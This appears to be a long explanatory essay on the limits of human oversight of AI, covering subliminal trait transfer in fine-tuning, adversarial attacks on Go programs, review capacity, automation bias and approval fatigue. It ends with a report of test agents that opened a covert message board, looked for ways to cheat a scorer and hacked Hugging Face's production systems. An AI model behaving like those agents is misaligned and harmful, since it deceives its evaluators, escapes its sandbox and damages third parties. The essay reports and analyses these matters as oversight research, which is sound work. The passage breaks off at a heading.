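A careful reader who came across one of the documents in the poisoning experiments would at least have seen something odd. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a stranger effect, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue a series of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tune a second model, the "student", on the numbers alone. Sometimes the student, for example by beginning a reply with "Purrfect!", also expresses a fondness for cats.

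In one of the original experiments, a model chose owls as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured owls, and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Cloud and colleagues also passed on harmful tendencies this way, even after filtering out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden message about owls that any reader could learn to decode. A simplified calculation suggests a different explanation.

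Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change Δ to the teacher's weights gives it a trait. Let *J* be the Jacobian that shows how the model's outputs on some text respond to small changes in its weights. The two models' outputs on that text then differ by about *J*Δ. If a small training step makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's, it changes the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, we multiply the two changes together:

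Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|².

A square can't be negative, so whatever the text is about, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's trait and usually moves it slightly closer. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind, but only for a single small step. In the experiments, the student took many steps and was trained only on the numbers the teacher had picked, not on the probabilities the teacher gave to every alternative.

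It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. If that's right, a developer could avoid the problem by fine-tuning in another way. But the paper didn't test OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably. It studies only models with public weights, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its fine-tuning service.

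Developers increasingly train models on other models' output, so the question matters to them. A person who inspected the numbers would correctly conclude that they contain no references to animals. To know that the numbers are risky to train on, a developer would have to know which model produced them and what that model was like.

### A dispute over where an idea came from

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists have adapted to edit DNA. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team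 had shared with Claude.

Mestre didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, *The New York Times* reported Anthropic's position that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

Both groups could also have found the same thing independently, as scientists often do. The agents' instructions and transcripts would show how much people had steered them, and a search of the training data could show whether Claude had learned from the Copenhagen work or something close to it. Only Anthropic has this material. Even a search that found no match would not settle the question completely, because the data might contain related ideas in other words.

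Any laboratory can test whether the enzyme system exists, regardless of where the discovery came from. Its function was still unknown in early October. The origin matters for questions such as who deserves the credit and whether Claude could make a comparable discovery in a field where nobody had already done the work.

### Learning from games that nobody played

Some AI systems learn from experience that no person has ever had. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself (self-play), starting with only the rules and no human games.

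AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these to explore the most promising sequences of moves, then picks a move. After each game, training adjusts the network so that it gives higher probabilities to the moves the search ranked highest and its estimates are closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, which produces better games to learn from.

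AlphaZero trained on about 44 million games of chess. A person who played ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. Nobody had to judge the moves, because the rules of chess determine who wins, but the rules don't explain any particular move.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and then to teach them to some of the world's best players.

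The researchers began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. They expected these positions to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned only near the end of its training. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse sequences it had rejected.

They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, which gives a score to any position when combined with the network's activations, *z*. The list had to score each position in the preferred sequence at least as highly as the matching position in the rejected one:

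*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step.

Many lists satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size. This leaves most entries at zero and makes the list more likely to represent one idea instead of a mixture. To test the method, they ran it on familiar concepts. It identified which pieces were on the board with 95 to 99 percent accuracy, but its accuracy was only about 75 percent for concepts taken from the chess program Stockfish.

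Schut and colleagues filtered the candidate concepts by testing whether each one could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They discarded the concept if that version didn't improve enough, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

The next filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between strong human players. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

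Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on three or four of the concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new ones based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
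| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero moved it there in two steps, stopping first on a square where it tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. The grandmaster, who called AlphaZero's move "clever", had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept beforehand and solved two of four afterwards.

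All four players improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The later puzzles were different from the earlier ones and may have been easier. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised with ordinary puzzles, although the researchers had made that kind of comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero. The players may have learned the particular concepts or just become more willing to consider strange moves.

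The result is still encouraging, because it suggests that the best human players can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, though it doesn't show how much. The method could find only concepts that AlphaZero represents in a simple way, and the filters kept only those that another network could learn from examples. Some of the discarded candidates may have been meaningless or useful in only one position, but others may have been good ideas that are hard to teach.

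### The weakness in superhuman Go programs

A system with enormous experience can also have a surprising weakness. KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go mainly by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. The new program repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned which positions led KataGo to make mistakes. It eventually won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting.

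The attacker beat KataGo with a trick, not by playing Go well. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and beat top programs without a computer's help.

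A competent player can see that the ring of stones is in danger by counting the empty points next to it. KataGo had played millions of games, but good players rarely create positions like this, so its training did little to teach it how to judge them. Its users had no reason to suspect the problem, since it won nearly all its games against people.

In a follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three ways to fix the weakness, including training KataGo on games against attackers. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero may have similar problems.

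This complicates the advice to trust a system because of its results. When a hospital finds that a diagnostic system outperforms its doctors on 10,000 patients, it has good evidence of how the system will perform on similar patients. It has much less evidence about patients with a rare combination of symptoms, and a doctor who disagrees with the system about one of them could be right. Go at least has clear rules, which allowed a computer to search for the Go programs' failures automatically.

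### Whether language models have concepts that people lack

A language model learns mainly from human writing, so it's less obvious that it would develop ideas as foreign as AlphaZero's. Taylor reports that the experts AISI interviewed disagreed about the extent and impact of non-human concepts.

The main reason to expect models to use familiar concepts is that people wrote most of their training text. A model can better predict what a doctor will write next if it represents diseases, symptoms and drugs roughly as doctors do. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) also gives some evidence that as models improve, they represent the same things in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from text and others from images. It suggests this happens because the models are all learning about the same world. But similarity between models doesn't show that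 they represent things as people do, since they could all have learned a pattern that people have missed.

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google showed that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Eye doctors had not known this was possible, but researchers could confirm the network's answers from the patients' records.

Besides training language models to imitate text, developers now train them by trial and error on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. Like self-play, this training rewards whatever works, whether or not a person would think of it. The argument from human writing weakens as more of a model's ability comes from this kind of training.

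Looking inside the models hasn't settled whether they have learned concepts that people lack. Researchers can easily label the features that match something they already know. Schut and colleagues criticize most interpretability research for forcing what machines know into the terms that people already use. But a feature that nobody can name could be a new concept, a mixture of several ordinary ones, or the result of a fault in the tool that extracted it.

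Some disagreements may arise because people use "non-human" to mean different things. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and separately working out its last digit. Schools don't teach addition this way, but the method is easy to understand. It would be much more serious if a model relied on a concept that people could not learn even with help. Public research on language models has found many unfamiliar methods, but no clear case of a concept that people have tried hard to explain without success. Few people have tried hard, so this is only weak evidence that no such concepts exist.

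### New words and lessons from models

If a model has a useful concept that people have no name for, one option is to invent a name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue for this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). People also invent names for their own concepts, such as "doomscrolling", which is easier to discuss than "reading bad news on a phone for longer than one meant to".

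A later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), explains how to teach a model such a word. Researchers add a new token to the model's vocabulary and collect examples of the behaviour it should stand for, such as flattering answers. They then train the list of numbers that represents the token and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Afterwards, a user can put the word in a request and get that kind of answer.

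The researchers also asked models to explain what the new words meant. They tested each explanation by replacing the word with it in a request and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations worked even though they included words that seemed unrelated to the behaviour. The researchers called these words machine-only synonyms. So a person may learn very little from an explanation that is accurate for the model.

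These experiments mostly used behaviours that already have names, which makes it possible to check whether the method works. Finding an unnamed concept worth naming is harder. Schut and colleagues recognized that explaining AlphaZero's concepts might require new language, but avoided the problem by using examples, which grandmasters are very good at learning from.

Another proposal is to have models do the teaching. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), by Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, describes conversations in which a model works out what a person already understands and adapts its explanations to fit. A doctor could ask why a scan looks suspicious, say which part of the answer made no sense, and ask for another example. The researchers accept that this is less suitable for high-stakes situations where the model might be deceptive, because the person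 would be relying on the model to explain itself honestly.

Testing the doctor on new cases would reduce that reliance. After the lesson, the doctor could look at scans the lesson had not covered and predict which ones the model would flag. If the predictions were usually right, the doctor would have learned something about how the model sorts scans, even if parts of its explanation were false. The doctor would still have to follow up with the flagged patients to find out whether they were ill.

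## Output that arrives faster than people can review it

Even a doctor who could judge all of a system's findings correctly would need time to look at them. When a system works faster than its reviewers, some of its work never gets a proper review. Delay is a separate problem, because a system that acts without waiting for approval can keep doing damage until somebody notices and stops it.

### How much people can review

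Suppose work arrives at a rate *A* and people can review it at a rate *R*. If *A* is the larger number, coverage (the share of the output that someone examines) can be no higher than

*R* / *A*.

If agents produce 40 code changes a day and a team can review 10, at least three quarters go unread. If the team insists on reading everything, the queue grows by 30 a day. After four working weeks it holds 600 changes, which is 60 working days of review.

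Queues can become a problem even when the team has enough capacity on average, because work arrives unevenly. Suppose a team can review *R* changes a day and an average of *A* arrive. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, a change takes an average of 1/(*R* − *A*) days to wait and be reviewed. For a team that can review 10 changes a day, that is half a day when an average of 8 arrive daily, two days when 9.5 arrive and ten days when 9.9 arrive.

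But *R* isn't fixed. A team under pressure can double it by spending half as long on each change. The team would still record every change as reviewed, so a steady review rate doesn't prove that people are keeping up.

### How much damage happens first

If a fault does harm at a steady rate *h*, and it takes a time *T* for someone to detect it, the harm done by then is

*h* × *T*.

Suppose an agent starts paying out 200 mistaken refunds of £50 every hour. A company that checks its accounts hourly could lose about £10,000 before it notices, and one that checks daily could lose £240,000. Extra reviewers wouldn't help the second company if they still looked only once a day, but it could limit its losses by, for example, capping the refunds an agent can issue in an hour.

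The trading firm Knight Capital shows how large *h* can be, although its system used no AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In July 2012, a technician installing a new program on Knight's order-sending system missed one of its eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a signal that switched it on. The function should have stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares, and it had not retested the function afterwards.

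When the market opened on 1 August, the server started sending orders continuously. Within about 45 minutes, it had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million from the malfunction, or about $10 million a minute.

Staff could have caught the fault before it did any harm. In the 90 minutes before the market opened, Knight's system sent them 97 automatic emails that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

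For a fault like this, *T* has to include the time it takes to stop the system as well as the time it takes to notice the problem. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened, but the system kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new program from the seven servers that had it, so the old function started running on those too.

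The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. A person had to watch the screen of its monitoring tool, which didn't display the limits. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in about one second, so an automatic cutoff could have prevented nearly all of the loss. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings.

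AI agents usually act more slowly than a trading system, but their mistakes can take longer to find. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's Gradient Institute, points out that programming is unusual because software can check the results and errors surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. In a long plan, an early error affects every later step, so the harm may grow faster than the formula suggests.

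### How many runs to read

A team that can't read everything can read a random sample. Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of an agent's runs. The chance that one randomly chosen run is free of the fault is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* runs are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

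When *p* is small, the answer is close to 3/*p*. The table assumes ten minutes to read each run and a 2,000-hour working year.

| How often the fault occurs | Runs to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2½ years |

By the same rule, someone who reads 3,000 random runs without finding a particular fault can be 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 runs.

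These numbers hardly depend on how many runs there are in total, provided the sample is a small part of them. A company with a million runs a day needs to read no more of them than a company with 100,000 does. Sampling can therefore find common faults with little reading, even as volume grows. Bodkin and colleagues use the same calculation to plan their comprehension audits, in which staff explain their work to an auditor. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits are enough for a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure.

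Sampling reveals that a fault exists but misses most instances of it. If 1 in 10,000 runs goes wrong, a million runs contain about 100 bad ones, and someone who reads 30,000 of them will probably see about three. Finding the fault can also take a long time. If reviewers read a random 1 percent of runs, an average of 100 faulty runs will have occurred by the time they read their first. This average is the same for common and rare faults, because a rare fault takes longer to find but occurs less often in the meantime.

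Reviewers can find a fault by reading fewer runs if they choose ones that look risky. If the chosen runs are ten times as likely as average to contain the fault, reviewers need to read only a tenth as many. But they need a way to tell which runs are risky, and it may miss kinds of fault that nobody expected.

### Eight times as much code

Code is the best-measured example of growing volume, because software companies record who wrote and reviewed each change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that in May Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

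Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. But reviewers still have to read the extra code, even if it is long-winded. If they had the same amount of time as before, each line would get an eighth of the attention.

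Anthropic says human review has become a new bottleneck, citing Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall speed. Suppose a feature takes four days to write and one day to review. If AI cuts the writing to half a day, the whole job takes 1.5 days instead of five, only 3.3 times as fast. Review now takes two thirds of the time instead of a fifth, which makes it the obvious place to save more time.

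In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that together made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. If that engineer had spent all their working hours that month reading the fixes, they would have had about 12 minutes for each. In this case, the company could also count the errors and see that they had almost disappeared, but the count could not show whether any of the fixes had introduced a different fault.

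An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them. That is a useful gain, because some very good engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through. The analysis also covered only bugs that caused an incident.

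Anthropic also reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less often than a year ago, and treats this as evidence that the code works. But staff would also correct it less often if they had stopped looking closely. One employee described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote a similar remark from the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Two remarks don't show how common this is, but both come from people who build these systems.

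### Review comments in open-source projects

Few companies publish data on how carefully their staff review code, so Bodkin and colleagues used public projects. They found that comments per line fell. This could mean that reviewers comment on fewer changes, say less about each one, or face longer changes, and the data can distinguish between these explanations.

They collected pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before merging, from 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were widely used, with the nine months to June 2026. To treat every period alike, they counted only the reviews and comments that arrived within eight weeks. They also limited how much one very long discussion or one very large change could affect the totals.

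The table leaves out accounts that submit changes in bulk. The last two rows follow from the study's monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

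People still reviewed most pull requests. They wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each, but comments per line fell further, mostly because the pull requests had become 65 to 110 percent longer. One would expect this if reviewers spent roughly the same amount of time on each change, regardless of its length.

Review fell much further for the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but 20 percent by June 2026. The accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from about 5 to 15 percent over the same period. Part of the decline in review comes from repositories that joined the data later. In repositories active throughout, people still reviewed 44 percent in June 2026. The study identified these accounts by volume alone, so some may submit routine updates that need little review.

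The measurements have other weaknesses. By the end, about 17 percent of pull requests contained traces of AI, which is a minimum because some ways of merging code erase them. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would normally read. Better code would also attract fewer comments. Public projects may not resemble an AI company, where reviewers know each other and can discuss a change in person.

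### Automation bias

People who have too much to review can save time by relying on the machine's judgment. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow the machine's bad advice.

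Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues put 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid, and half used only the instruments. Those with the aid missed events that the others caught. The aid, which was meant to make them safer, seems to have replaced some of their own checking.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each scan came with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong.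 Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent.

The suggestions didn't come from a real system, so the study shows how doctors respond to advice they believe is from AI, but not how often a hospital's tool would mislead them. Every scan came with a suggestion, so the study also doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done unaided. But experience protected them only partly, since even the most experienced misrated more than half of the scans with wrong suggestions.

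The option to overrule a machine can also make people more willing to rely on it. In the *Putting a human in the loop* experiment, among participants who had to delegate a prediction entirely, 66 percent chose an algorithm over another person. The share was 7 percentage points higher when participants could adjust the recommendation. Participants also followed the algorithm's recommendations more closely than a person's, although the recommendations were almost always identical.

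### Approval fatigue

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Each request also interrupts the user's own work.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of requests if only one in a thousand were dangerous.

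A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see whether the reviewer rejects it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. Testers rejected it about 17 percent of the time when it came early in a session, but about 5 percent of the time when it came after 50 or more requests.

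Anthropic was replacing most permission requests with an automated check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and these figures support that decision. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own computers, so real users may be more careful. This objection applies less to the decline from 17 to 5 percent, because the testers had equally little to lose throughout the session.

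Users often turn off an AI agent's requests for permission. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Reviewers who miss faults also have to read more runs. The calculation of how many runs to read was based on reviewers recognising every fault they see. If they recognise only a fraction *d*, they need to read about 3/(*pd*) runs. For a fault that occurs in 1 run in 10,000, a reviewer who noticed only 13.6 percent of faults would have to read about 220,000 runs instead of 30,000. Reading a transcript is a different task from answering a permission request, so *d* could be much higher. A company can measure *d* by planting faults in the transcripts its staff review.

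### Asking people less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and argues that asking for approval of every action can be less safe than asking about fewer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous and evenly spaced, and asks the user to approve every one. Suppose also, based on the testers' results, that the user catches 17 percent of the dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5 percent after that. On average, the user would catch only 0.6 of the 10 dangerous actions.

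If a filter selects just 50 actions for approval, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, the user catches 1.4 on average. That is more than twice as many as without the filter, even though the other two dangerous actions go ahead unseen. A filter that missed six of the ten would still do slightly better than asking about everything. But in each case most of the dangerous actions get through, so a system that can do serious damage needs some other protection as well.

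Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay attention when a question is about their own goals and doesn't come up every minute, though they also have more reasons to reject a plan, which may not be what they wanted.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Someone who approves a sensible plan and then stops watching will miss any step where the agent departs from it.

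Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats quick approvals as a sign of success and trains the next model on them, the model learns to produce whatever tired people accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. This extends the problem with training on human ratings, because reviewers' weaknesses get worse over a day. They don't present a case in which this has happened.

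They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions in the middle of a long task. They also cite people's accounts of losing concentration, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures how well people supervise an agent. The testers' results are more direct evidence, but they cover only single sessions, so they can't show whether people get better or worse over months of practice.

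### Losing the skill to review

Rest can restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it can't supply a skill the reviewer never learned. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 software developers, mostly junior engineers, learned Trio, a programming library that was new to them. They completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz. Participants were randomly assigned to learn with or without an AI assistant, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the assistant caused it.

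The group with AI scored 17 percent lower on the quiz, which Anthropic describes as nearly two letter grades, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. AI use impaired participants' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read code and find faults in it, all of which someone needs to review an agent's code.

Participants' scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But participants chose how to use it, and the ones who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

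The experiment tested people minutes after they first used a library. It suggests a risk for the next generation of reviewers, who may be learning to program with an agent that does most of the programming. It doesn't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have, which was Bainbridge's worry about process operators.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds a similar pattern across controlled experiments. AI help can improve people's performance while they are using it, but their later performance without it stays flat or gets worse, depending on how the tool works. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale, because experiments are too small to show this and companies' usage data record what people produce with AI, not what they can do without it.

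The distinction matters when choosing reviewers, because good work no longer shows that a person could have done it alone. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. The website did not enforce limits on AI use, so two users could submit equally good work and have very different skills. Yao linked their records to two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it instead of practising. A company could likewise sometimes ask its reviewers to do some of the work without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for keeping up skills.

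### Whether accountability makes people check more

Reviewers may check less carefully when they think someone or something else is also checking. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes this as diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task when they share it, whether with a person or a machine. For example, a programmer might approve a change because an automated reviewer has already passed it.

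One possible remedy is to make a named person answer for the decision. The evidence is encouraging but mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots using airline-style automation in a flight simulator. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

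The second result doesn't prove that feeling accountable caused the extra checking, since the pilots who felt accountable may already have been more careful. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reported benefits among people who saw themselves as accountable, this time in two groups of participants. Wilkins lists later experiments in which accountability improved performance, but notes that there is little research on people working with automation.

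Just adding a signature box to an approval form may therefore change very little. Asking reviewers to explain a decision to a colleague seems more likely to make them feel accountable, which is the effect Bodkin and colleagues hope their audits would have. Explaining decisions would also take time. If reviewers respond by spending twice as long on each change, *R* halves, and the company has to accept lower coverage, a longer queue or less output from its agents.

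## Many agents acting at once

A company that can't read every run could read a few very carefully. This works best when the runs are independent, so that each one gives the reader new evidence and they don't interact in important ways. Copies of the same model often aren't independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes and may influence each other.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

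Suppose an insurer introduces a new rule, and each of its 100 claims handlers has a 5 percent chance of misreading it. If they read it independently, about five will get it wrong, and the chance that more than 15 do is less than 1 in 10,000. Now suppose 100 copies of an AI model do the work instead. The model also has a 5 percent chance of misreading the rule, but every copy reads it the same way. The average number of mistaken copies is still five, but there is a 95 percent chance that none is wrong and a 5 percent chance that all 100 are.

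Correlated errors are mistakes that copies of a model, or similar models, make together. They make second opinions less useful. If three people judge each claim independently and each is wrong 5 percent of the time, a majority vote is wrong only

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 percent

of the time. Suppose three copies of a model are also wrong 5 percent of the time each, but on 4 percent of claims they all fail together. Voting can't correct those, so the majority is still wrong on just over 4 percent of claims.

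In general, if the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* copies' answers is only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. When *ρ* is 0.5, 100 copies are worth about two independent workers. When it is 0.1, they are worth about nine.

The human side of this comparison is only an illustration. Real claims handlers may also make correlated errors if they took the same training course or used the same faulty manual.

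Most of the evidence on AI models comes from comparing different models, which probably share fewer flaws than copies of a single model would. Even so, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. One Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed. More accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong.

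*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in a set of more than 12,000. Each of the 160 had nine wrong options. On one question all 37 models chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 of them did. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this.

Copies don't always act alike, as AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 showed. An advantage of shared flaws is that someone who finds one in one copy knows to look for it in the rest, and one corrected instruction may fix them all.

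Correlation affects how to choose a sample. Reading 3,000 runs chosen at random from all the runs will probably reveal a fault that occurs in one run in a thousand. But if the fault affects every run on one day in a thousand, someone who reads 3,000 runs from a single day will almost certainly miss it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. Tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some had impossible tasks and, while looking for ways to cheat, found they could leave messages for each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and that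 about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of the company's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

The agents shared a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would score them. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they got each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

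The copies also got stuck on the same tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Because the copies failed at the same tasks, many were simultaneously looking for a way to cheat.

### When agents influence each other

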